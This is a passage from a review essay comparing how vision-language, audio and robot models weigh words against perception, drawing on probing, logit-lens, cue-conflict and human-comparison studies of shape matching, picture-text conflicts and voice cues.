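| Two sizes of the image model DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| CLIP's image and text halves | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image half | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text half | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the gap between image models and text models is about three times as large as the gap within either group. But the small gaps within each group are between closely related models. DINOv3 was much further from CLIP, another image model, than from a text model, so the threefold difference does not isolate the effect of using images rather than words.

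The measure may also exaggerate the gaps with CLIP because it compares the similarity values directly. If one model's similarities were all 0.5 higher than another's, the measured gap would be 0.5, ten times the smallest gap, even though the two patterns were identical. Such a shift would not affect a correlation.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They connected an image classifier to a language model using pictures with text, but left a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, out of this training. Both models had already learned these concepts. If their geometries matched closely, the connection should have extended to the missing concepts, just as a map between two languages can translate words that were not used to build it. The combined model identified the missing concepts in only 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. People may also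 need some experience of linking the senses. Gideoni and colleagues cite research in which people who gained sight after being blind could not at first recognise by eye what they had only felt, but could some days later.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial convergence is likely, and the conclusions of the matching studies require only a partial match. The structure that models share may also be mostly conceptual. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and found that the dimensions common to many of them mainly separated kinds of objects, while those specific to a few models were more related to low-level visual properties. The common dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the specific ones did (42% versus 37%).

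Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared geometry but doubt that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. People with similar bodies and brains, living on the same planet, take the photographs and write the text. Models could converge because their data have this common origin.

### Training on human similarity judgments

Training on people's judgments can also make a model arrange images more as people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched people, but its training data and objective mattered much more. The researchers then used one set of human judgments to learn a linear transformation of each network's representations, which substantially improved the match on two other sets. Since a linear transformation can only reweight and combine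 what a network already represents, much of the mismatch came from how the networks weighted information rather than from missing information.

A later method from Muttenthaler's group, AligNet (2025), changes vision models themselves by training them to reproduce the structure of human similarity judgments. E, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* that this training gives the models a more human-like hierarchy of concepts.

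E and colleagues trained vision-language models on people's odd-one-out choices and on written explanations of those choices. They used the jackknife to find the dimension that mattered most to each choice, then had a language model write the explanation based on it. The vision-language models learned to write such an explanation before choosing. The table gives the percentage of people's choices that three sizes of Qwen3-VL predicted correctly on about 450,000 triplets left out of training.

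| Size | Untrained, answering at once | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

The trained models still fell well short of the 68.7% ceiling, and the largest model gained less than one point over reasoning without training. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on one general test of image understanding and fell by up to 3.6 points on another. The training data also included general image tasks, which might account for the gains.

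E and colleagues report that the match with brain activity also improved. However, they set any decreases to nearly zero before drawing their brain maps because they considered them tiny, so the maps cannot show where the match got worse.

Before training, writing out their reasoning brought the models' choices 12 to 18 points closer to people's. The training then taught them to give better verbal reasons. Since both improvements came from verbal reasoning, a closer match with people's judgments of pictures doesn't by itself show that a model has become less verbal.

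### What a matching geometry guarantees

If two systems have the same distances between a set of items, they will behave identically on any task that depends only on those distances. The generalized context model, for example, would predict the same classifications for both. But this holds only for the items tested.

Models and people can arrange images similarly without sharing the same concepts. Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16 had a dimension that looked like people's dimension for animals but also gave high weights to cages and mesh. The network and people often made the same choices for different reasons. Sanders and colleagues also note that their models might judge the grain or shininess of a rock from different features of the photograph than people do. Changing one feature at a time, for example by covering a cage or smoothing a rock's surface, would reveal more about these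 differences than another correlation would.

The distances between states also don't determine what each state is like in itself. If red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, moving every colour to the next corner leaves all the distances unchanged. Larger and less regular sets allow fewer such rearrangements, which is why it is possible to match words to images without paired examples.

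The choice of items also affects how hard the test is. All 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out studies have English names, and a system given only these names could reproduce much of people's arrangement. The rocks are a harder test because two pieces of granite can look quite different and still share a name.

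## Matching shapes, faces and object parts that have no name

Names are also little help in matching many parts of familiar objects. Someone matching the pedal in pictures of two different bicycles can look for "the pedal" in each. Few people could name the point where the head tube meets the top tube, so they would have to match it by comparing the pictures by eye. A model that relies on names should match the pedal much more easily than this joint, even if its internal states contain enough detail to match both.

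Shahgir and colleagues tested this prediction with object parts, shapes and faces, using open vision-language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each question showed two pictures. The first had one item labelled "REF". The second had four items labelled A to D, one of which matched it, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The researchers measured performance in three ways. For a direct answer, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so it had to produce a letter at once. For written reasoning, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step before choosing. The third measure was a probe that compared the model's internal states for a small square around the reference with its states for a square around each option. The probe matched each token in the reference square to the most similar token in the option's square and chose the option with the highest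 total similarity. It requires no training, and its published scores are for the layer where it did best.

### Results with and without names

The object parts came from SPair-71k, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked the same points on different objects of the same kind. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the points by hand into those with well-known names, such as the pedal, and those without, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. This gave more than 11,000 questions of each type.

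For shapes, they compared ten common ones, such as circles and stars, with "squiggles", smooth curves through random points. For faces, they compared celebrities whom the model could name with computer-generated people. Everyone in both groups was an East Asian man, so a model could not find the match from gender or ethnicity alone. They used Google's image generator to make four new pictures of each person, so any artefacts it introduced were the same for both groups.

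| Model and items | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Probe | Probe minus better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
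| Qwen3-VL-8B, unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% | 45.2 |

Once Qwen3-VL-8B could write out its reasoning, it did almost as well as the probe on named parts but fell 13.7 points short on unnamed ones. The 2B model's reasoning shows how names can help. In one example, it noted that the reference point was on an aeroplane's nose cone, worked out where each option was, and chose the one on the other nose cone. In another, it described two of the four points on a car as being at the top of the rear window, although one was at the bottom, and chose the wrong point.

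Written reasoning reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points. This resembles verbal overshadowing in people, who can become worse at recognising a face after describing it. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the model generates inaccurate descriptions, which lead to wrong answers. But reasoning substantially reduced accuracy only in the 4B and 8B Qwen models. In Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, it changed accuracy on squiggles by less than three points in either direction.

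The probe also did worse without names, so some of the difficulty comes from the internal states rather than from how the model uses them. Qwen3-VL-8B's better answer fell by 17.4 points from named to unnamed parts, while the probe fell by 7.0. The two drops were nearly equal from celebrities to unknown faces, at 19.5 points for the answer and 18.7 for the probe, so the 8B model may have done worse on unknown faces mainly because it represented them less distinctly. The face results are better evidence of unused information in the 2B and 4B models, where the gap between probe and answer grew by 7 to 10 points.

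Shahgir and colleagues found a similar pattern for art styles. With written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the painting in the same style 73.0% of the time when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it could not. However, the test counted two paintings as having the same style if they had the same painter, so a model that could identify the painters could answer without comparing styles.

### Reading words from visual tokens

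If a model matches things by name, the names should appear in its internal states between receiving the image and giving the answer. Shahgir and colleagues looked for them with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The last step of a language model converts its final internal state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to states from earlier layers to find which word would score highest if the model stopped there. Researchers can apply it to visual tokens as well as to words.

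In Gemma 3 12B, one visual token from a picture of a star produced unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30. It then produced "triangle" and "pointed", followed by "star" around layer 34 and later "five". A token from a picture of the singer Jungkook produced his name and then "BTS", his band. A token from a squiggle produced "legs".

To compare many pictures, the researchers collected the top words for all the tokens of each item and measured how much the sets for two items differed:

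D = 1 − (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

If the tokens of a star give "star", "pointed" and "shape", and those of a circle give "circle", "round" and "shape", they share one of five distinct words, so D is 0.8. If the tokens of one squiggle give "legs", "line" and "shape", and those of another give "line", "shape" and "curve", they share two of four, so D is 0.5. In both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the average D was consistently higher for common shapes and celebrities than for squiggles and unknown faces.

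The logit lens can only return words, so it would show even a state that stores the exact outline of a squiggle as a word. Finding "star" with the lens also doesn't show that the model uses the name. Squiggles also resemble one another more than a star resembles a circle, so almost any measure would separate them less.

### Teaching invented names

To test whether names affect matching, Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B to name ten squiggles. The training used single pictures of one or two shapes and questions such as "Is this a cup?", so the models never practised matching shapes between pictures. The names were ordinary words such as "brick" in one set, people's names in another, and random strings such as "0QK2Z2" in the third. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers on the squiggle-matching task.

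| Names learned | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary words | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped both models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the sets that made the logit-lens words more distinct also improved matching more. After learning ordinary words, it wrote that the reference was a stack of bricks and chose the option it also called a stack of bricks. Gemma gained most from random strings, which are several tokens long. Shahgir and colleagues do not have a firm explanation for the difference.

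This is better evidence than the comparison of stars with squiggles, because the shapes were the same before and after training. But a model cannot learn ten names without learning to tell the ten shapes apart. The probe also matched squiggles better after training, at every layer in Qwen3-VL-2B, so training changed how the model represented the shapes. The names may have helped directly, or practice in telling the shapes apart may have been enough.

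A control group of models could practise on the same squiggles without names, for example by judging which of two is larger. A more direct test would give two squiggles the same name. A model that matches by name should then confuse those two more often, even though it has had more practice with both.

### Training on the matching task

Shahgir and colleagues also trained the original models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity, more than after learning any set of names. Yet the words the logit lens read from it were less distinct than after it learned ordinary words as names.

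The model also improved on mazes, which consist of straight lines and right angles and did not appear in training. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 99.4% on mazes with a grid size of 4 and from 24.0% to 62.8% on those with a grid size of 10. Any names the model had assigned to the training squiggles would not have helped with mazes. Shahgir and colleagues therefore attribute the original failures to a shortcut that models learn in standard training, not to an architecture that cannot compare shapes visually.

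The conclusion about the architecture is well supported, at least for shapes of moderate complexity, because the same network solved the task once its weights had changed. Whether the original failure was a habit is less clear. That explanation implies that the model could already compare squiggles but relied on naming them, whereas it may have lacked the skill until it was trained on the 1,000 examples.

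The results for object parts also cast some doubt on the idea that training replaced naming with visual comparison. After training on squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B improved by 15.7 points on named parts but only 5.7 on unnamed ones. Gemma 3 4B improved by 9.4 points on named parts and 2.1 on unnamed ones. If the models had mainly learned to compare things without naming them, they should have improved at least as much on unnamed parts.

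Some of the improvement may come from the models learning to locate the labelled items and report the right letter, which would help with any question in this format. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-2B also became slightly better at describing in its own words what had changed between two scenes. A language model graded the descriptions, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10.

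### A probe with the same information as the answer

The probe in these experiments has an advantage over the model, because the researchers give the probe the locations of the reference and the options, which the model has to find itself. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) instead fits a probe to the internal state at the position where the model produces its answer.

In Zhang's version of the squiggle task, the two pictures contained exact copies of the same four shapes in new positions. A probe given the shapes' locations only has to check whether the pixels are the same, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it was right every time. The model itself was right 41% of the time, and the probe at the answer position was right 64% of the time.

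The accuracy gap between this second probe and the model's answer was only 1.8 points larger for squiggles than for nameable shapes in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 2.8 points larger in the 2B model. Names raised the accuracy of both the probe and the answer, and Zhang concludes that names do not explain the gap.

The 2B model's result is less clear after correction for its preference for particular letters, which left a gap of 6.0 points for squiggles and none for nameable shapes. The two studies' tasks also differ in other ways, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63% of the questions about nameable shapes correctly in Zhang's version but 99.7% in the original.

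Names therefore seem to make matching easier. But the original probe's high scores on squiggles are only weak evidence that the models matched the shapes internally and failed to report the match because they had no word for it. Zhang also found that Qwen3-VL-8B did not take full advantage of names. It was tested separately on naming the reference shape and on finding the option with a given name, and combining the two steps would give about 82% accuracy. Its direct answers were 19 percentage points less accurate.

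Zhang then looked for where the comparison happens. Open models generally encode each picture separately, so the language model has to compare them. It does this through attention, which lets one token take in information from others. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that link the second picture to the first. Spreading their attention evenly over the first picture reduced accuracy on squiggles from 41% to 24%. The same change to other sets of heads reduced it by at most 3.6 points.

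For exact copies, the result of the comparison reaches the answer position, but the model does not seem to use it in the form the probe reads, since removing or amplifying that part of the state changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For parts of different objects, the failure comes earlier. The visual tokens contain enough information to match the parts, but the heads compare them only weakly, and the result doesn't reach the answer position.

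Training can correct much of this second failure. Zhang trained only the 32 heads, using 2,000 questions about object parts, and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on such questions from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so the choice of heads mattered less than the training. Similar training lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%. Matching exact copies and matching corresponding parts therefore do not seem to be a single skill.

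*Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) reports a related gap in searching for pictures with text. For every property tested, the pictures' own representations separated its values better than text queries did, so the distinctions were present but hard to select with words alone. Adding the relevant visual contrast to a query improved the search.

### How a question changes the visual tokens

The results of probing visual tokens can also depend on the question the model received. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the picture so that the model could use it while processing the visual tokens. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly on pictures of a few coloured shapes.

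When the question was about red shapes, for instance, a probe could detect from an object's tokens whether the question referred to that object. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. When the text before the picture only described the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

Song and colleagues then calculated how an object's tokens differ between questions that refer to it and questions that don't. Adding this difference to another object's tokens made the model treat that object as relevant too. In one example, the model was asked to count the green shapes in a picture with only one, and it answered "2" after the researchers added the difference to the tokens of a blue cross. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and almost always for yes-or-no questions and questions about position. Differences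 calculated from the simple shapes also worked on photographs.

The wording also affected how strongly the tokens encoded shape and colour. An instruction to focus on shape made them encode each object's shape more strongly, with a much smaller effect on colour, and an instruction to focus on colour did the opposite. When the researchers froze the tokens of the relevant object partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops every later change to those tokens, not only the stronger encoding, so the loss of confidence could have other causes.

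People also direct their visual attention according to instructions, so these effects do not make the models more verbal than people. The marker for a relevant object does not seem to depend on the object's name, since it transferred from coloured shapes to everyday objects. But Song and colleagues measured only common shapes and colours. If a question cannot strengthen the encoding of a squiggle's outline in the same way, unnamed things would be at a further disadvantage. Repeating the experiment with squiggles would test this.

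### Familiarity and the need for a human comparison

Things with names are usually more familiar than things without, and often simpler and easier to tell apart. Pictures of stars are common in training data, but any particular squiggle is new to the model. The difference between named and unnamed items could therefore come from familiarity or visual difficulty. Names also help people, so the comparison needs human participants. Neither Shahgir and colleagues nor Zhang tested any.

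*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial human comparison and results for larger commercial models. The task was to judge whether rotating one written character would produce another. Nine people each judged 60 pairs from five scripts and made no mistakes, taking an average of 2.3 seconds with printed English letters and 2.9 seconds with Malayalam. The table gives the models' accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

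| Model | Printed English | Handwritten English | 50 handwritten scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3% | 68.3% | 76.9% |

The models did much worse than people, but the pattern does not fit a simple effect of names. Both models were less accurate on handwritten English letters, which have names, than on characters from the 50 scripts, most of which are much less common. Familiarity mattered more when the second character was smaller instead of rotated, with both models scoring above 96% on English letters, printed or handwritten, but only 80% and 83% on the 50 scripts.

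People made no mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether names help them less than they help models. The models' scores on rotation also depend on how readily they answered "yes". On the 50 scripts, Gemini rejected 99% of the false pairs but accepted only 55% of the true ones.

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with simple descriptions such as "a sketch of a dog", without mentioning rotation. Its accuracy at recognising rotated sketches rose from 56% to 91%, which they take as evidence that words help the language model use shape information from the vision encoder. But the model rejected every false pair before and after training, so it may already have been able to tell the pairs apart, and training may only have lowered its threshold for answering "yes". The four-way choice that Shahgir and colleagues used avoids this problem.

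*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a wider range of visual tasks that are hard to solve in words. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on 388 questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. Newer models have since replaced both. On "Find the Same", the task closest to matching, adults scored 80% and the best model 26.5%. The benchmark has no comparable set of nameable items, so the models' lower scores could come from a reliance on names or from generally weaker vision.

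Models can also do badly when the answer has a name. In *GestaltBench* (2026), people and models had to combine local cues into a whole and say in their own words what they saw. People averaged 66% and did better than the models overall, although the best model beat them in one of the 12 task families, with 88% against 71%. In another family, people scored 89% and the best model scored 18%. Vision-language models therefore have perceptual difficulties that a missing word cannot explain.

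The gap between the original probe and the better answer on squiggles also varied with model size. It fell from 45.2 points in the 2B Qwen3-VL model to 29.0 in the 8B model, but rose from 50.0 points in the 2B InternVL3.5 model to 57.8 in the 14B model. Results for small open models may therefore not hold for the largest current models.

A fair comparison would give people and current models the same named and unnamed items, with the two sets matched for how easy the items are to tell apart. People would see the pictures only briefly, so that they make some mistakes, and some of them would rehearse digits to limit silent naming. If models rely on names more than people do, the models' accuracy should drop more than people's when the items have no names.

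## Answering when the picture and the text disagree

When someone shows a model a picture of a yellow banana and asks what colour it is, the answer "yellow" could come from the picture or from what the model has learned about bananas. If the banana in the picture is purple, the answer shows which one the model relied on. Psychologists used such conflicts to study how people combine their senses, and researchers now use them to study how models combine pictures, sounds and text.

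### Reading weights from small conflicts

In a cue-conflict experiment, the experimenter gives an observer two slightly different cues to the same quantity and measures where the answer falls between them. Suppose a picture puts a marker at 0.40 on a line from 0 to 1, and a sentence puts it at 0.50. An answer of 0.42 is 80% of the way from the sentence's value to the picture's, so the picture had a weight of 0.8 and the sentence 0.2.

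The best weights depend on how reliable the cues are. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most accurate estimate weights each cue by the inverse of its variance:

w_image = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

Suppose the observer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 with the picture alone and 0.06 with the sentence alone. An ideal observer weights each source in proportion to its inverse variance, which is 1,111 for the picture and 278 for the sentence. The picture therefore gets a weight of 1,111/1,389, or 0.8, and the best answer is 0.42. If the experimenter blurs the picture until the observer's errors with it alone have a standard deviation of 0.12, its inverse variance falls to 69. Its weight then drops to 69/347, or 0.2, and the best answer moves to 0.48.

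Research that Xie and Alanwar review found that people come close to the ideal when they judge things by sight and touch, relying more on touch as the view gets noisier. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because people usually locate things more precisely by sight than by hearing. People also deviate from the ideal. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) cites one experiment in which people gave sight too much weight and another in which listeners differed in how they weighted a speaker's face and voice. These experiments set one sense against another, so they show what good weighting looks like but not how people weigh a picture against a sentence.

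### A marker on a ruler

Xie and Alanwar tested six open vision-language models on that second kind of conflict. A picture showed a red marker on a ruled line, either as a sharp dot or as a blob with varying amounts of blur and noise. A sentence gave the marker's position exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.44 and 0.56". The picture and the sentence each had six levels of reliability, which made 36 combinations. Xie and Alanwar told the models in the prompt that both described the same marker, although the two positions differed by 0.05 or 0.10 on conflict trials.

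The researchers estimated the ideal weights from each model's own errors with one cue at a time, then compared them with the weights the model used. A slope of 1 means the model's weight on the picture changes as much as the ideal weight does. If the ideal weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the model's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the slope is 0.5. The slopes depend on whether the ideal observer treats every position in the stated range as equally likely, as the wording implies, or assumes a bell curve instead.

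| Model | Slope, equally likely positions | Slope, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models therefore relied more on the picture when it was the more reliable cue, but they adjusted too little. Their average weights are better evidence of a preference for text than their shallow slopes, because a model that always gave the picture a weight of 0.9 would have a slope of 0. On average, the models gave the picture a weight between 0.01 and 0.49, while the ideal was between 0.15 and 0.54.

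Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 can therefore mean that a model copied the sentence on most trials and read the ruler on the rest, rather than blending the two. Copying was the right response when the sentence gave an exact position, but it did so at only one of its six levels. The midpoint is also easy to work out and already in the form of the answer, whereas reading a ruler requires a visual measurement. People in a hurry might copy it too, but Xie and Alanwar did not test people.

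The models did not always lean towards the text. When the picture was clean and the sentence exact, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the picture a weight of 0.70, although the sentence should have determined the answer. When the ruler's markings were removed, however, five models gave the picture almost no weight (0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20).

### Purple bananas and other surprises

A picture can also conflict with what a model has learned about an object. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple or a stop sign green, and drew a box around each. They asked "What color is the banana inside the box?" and, in a second version, replaced "banana" with "object". The models named the visible colour on 64 to 79% of the clean images. Using the object's name lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the drop was statistically clear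 in five of the six models. For things with no usual colour, such as cups, using the name made no difference or raised the probability slightly.

In five models, fading the colours in the photographs increased the effect of the name relative to that of the visible colour. A model that weighted evidence well would show this change, since faint colours are weaker evidence. However, the drop of 4 to 9 points measures only the effect of the word. A model can recognise a banana without being given its name, so its knowledge of bananas may have influenced its answers to both versions of the question.

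*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used stranger pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. It included a picture only if the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. Even so, eleven open models preferred the answer the picture supported in 64 to 82% of cases. Blurring the picture and having a stronger expectation each lowered this share, and their effects were additive. But together they explained only 3 to 10% of the differences between cases, so most of what decides a particular conflict is still unknown.

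The models' preference for the picture's answer depended mostly on the object itself. Greying the object reduced this preference in nearly every model, while greying an equal area elsewhere had little effect. Three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also relied more on the picture when it was clearer. They gave the picture's answer 83 to 91% of the time when shown only the surprising object, and 30 to 51% when shown a random part of the picture with the same area.

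However, an expectation may be perceptual rather than verbal. Vision-language models learn from photographs as well as text, and in both, pirates presumably appear with parrots on their shoulders more often than with eagles.

### The Stroop effect

Words can also interfere with what people see. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop had people name the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, such as "red" printed in green. Xie and Alanwar report that naming a hundred of these took 110.3 seconds on average, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. The ink colours did not slow people down when they read the words instead. Children who cannot yet read show little of this interference, so it seems to come from practice at reading, which brings the written word to mind before the name of the ink colour.

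Fluent readers cannot easily ignore a word even when it is irrelevant, so text interferes to some extent with visual judgments in people as well as in models. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare, because Stroop measured delays and the model experiments count answers. The Stroop task also requires people to say a colour name, which may favour the written word over the colour they see. Vision-language models always answer in text, which may put pictures at the same disadvantage in every test.

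### Stronger evidence or heavier weighting

When a picture and a text disagree, a model can answer from the text because it gives text too much weight or because the text is clearer. Barua and colleagues separated these explanations using 2,765 questions in which a picture supported one answer and a passage supported another. In one example, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage describes a grey one. To vary the clarity of each source, the researchers blurred the pictures to different degrees and replaced different numbers of words in the passages.

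Nobody can average "blue" and "grey", so the researchers used log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other. Their formula for the log-odds of the passage's answer is

s = π + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

where π is the model's preference with neither source, e_T is how far the passage alone shifts that preference, and e_V is how far the picture alone shifts it. An ideal observer would set both weights, β_T and β_V, to 1 if the two sources were independent. With fitted weights, the formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation in the preferences of three small open models, and 69% for a fourth. The researchers had fitted it only to cases in which at most one source was damaged, and tested it on cases in which both were.

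The undamaged passages provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures, since the answer is written out in a passage but a picture has to be interpreted. This difference can hide a preference for pictures. On photographs of real-world scenes, the passages gave Qwen3.5-4B 2.88 times as much evidence as the pictures, and the model gave text 0.675 times the weight of images. Multiplying the two gives 1.94, so text had nearly twice the influence of images despite its lower weight. On scanned documents, the same calculation gives 1.44 × 0.661, or 0.95, so the pictures had slightly more influence.

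GLM-4.6V-Flash also weighted pictures more heavily. Gemma 3 weighted the two sources about equally or slightly favoured text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured text by up to 45%. Earlier researchers described models as having "blind faith in text", but at least some of that behaviour seems to come from tests in which the text was much easier to use than the picture.

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, found a similar mixture with different questions. Relative to an ideal observer, two LLaVA models gave text 1.23 and 1.32 times the weight of images, Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced at 0.94, and InternVL3 favoured images at 0.68. When a document was wrong, all four models often gave up correct answers, from 35% of the time for InternVL3 to 71% for the smaller LLaVA model.

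Basavaraj and Chandel also checked whether models that seemed to follow the text were doing so. A model that sees a cat, reads "dog" and answers "dog" may just tend to answer "dog", so they paired each question with its reverse, in which the picture shows the dog and the text mentions the cat. The models gave the same answer to both versions in 28 to 41% of pairs, which means that neither the picture nor the text determined those answers. In LLaVA-1.6, this happened as often as following the text both times. A test that used only one version would have wrongly attributed many answers to the text.

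### When the voice contradicts the words

The evidence for reliance on words is stronger in speech. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) made 2,000 clips in which the words contradict the voice about properties such as age, emotion and pitch, including those in which a young adult claims to be elderly. Twelve audio models chose the answer that matched the voice 15.3% of the time and the answer that matched the words 64.3%. Random guessing among the four options would match the voice 25% of the time.

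Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps most properties of the voice. GPT-4o Audio improved from 8.6% to 43.9%, and Audio Flamingo 3 from 17.4% to 38.8%. The words had evidently kept the models from using information in the voice. But the models still got most answers wrong, so they were also poor at judging voices. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports the same weakness in audio models, which tended to label emotions "neutral" even in clips with no words.

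Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems on conversations in which the caller's voice should change what the system does. When a crying caller insisted to an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, every system ended the call in all five runs. When a frightened caller authorised an $8,400 bank transfer, the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. Yet three of the four could usually tell a distressed or frightened voice from a calm one when asked directly. When forbidden to act on the wording alone, the systems stopped 15 of the 20 transfers but still ended 19 of the 20 calls from the crying caller.

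Five people listened to the opening clips and heard the intended emotion every time. They did not play the dispatcher, so the experiment does not show whether they would have kept the caller on the line. The age test is a more direct comparison because people and systems judged the same voices. Four older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child. The listeners' median estimates for these voices ranged from 40 to 85 years, while GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age every time. The sample is tiny and the voices are synthetic, but people relied on the sound of the voice much more than the systems did.

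### Questions that do not need the picture

A model may ignore a picture because it can do well without one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks without telling the models. On average, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. In a separate test, the models often described pictures they had not received.

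Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it did better than every commercial model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how people write the questions and answer options.

These scores do not show how much the models use images when they have them. A model that scores 75% on four-option questions with the images would still score about 25%, a third as much, by guessing at random without them. More importantly, when the text and the picture both indicate the right answer, a model can still use the text after the picture is removed. A person who knew the subject could also do well without the picture.

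Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied questions whose wording reveals less about the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. Without an image, accuracy fell to near chance. But when the researchers deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, two models lost only about three percentage points, and two others showed no steady decline. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may have contained much of the missing information.

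In another test, Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object they asked about with something unrelated. Six models still said the original object was there in 27 to 63% of the photographs. They leaned towards "yes" more strongly than they did with no image, so the rest of the scene contributed to their answers. A wrong answer about the object can therefore still come mostly from the picture, much as someone who glances at a baseball field might assume there is a glove.

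### Robots that ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Some of them ignore the instruction almost completely, which suggests that training on language does not give models a general preference for words.

Xie and Alanwar tested one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on simulated household tasks. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the same scene can go with any of ten goals, so the robot needs the instruction to identify the goal. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own set of objects on the table, so the robot can identify the task from the scene alone. The researchers kept the scene but replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible there. They then repeated the test with a second model, π0.5.

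| Outcome after the swap | Goal, OpenVLA-OFT | Goal, π0.5 | Object, OpenVLA-OFT | Object, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the instructed task | 97% | 97% | 0% | 28% |

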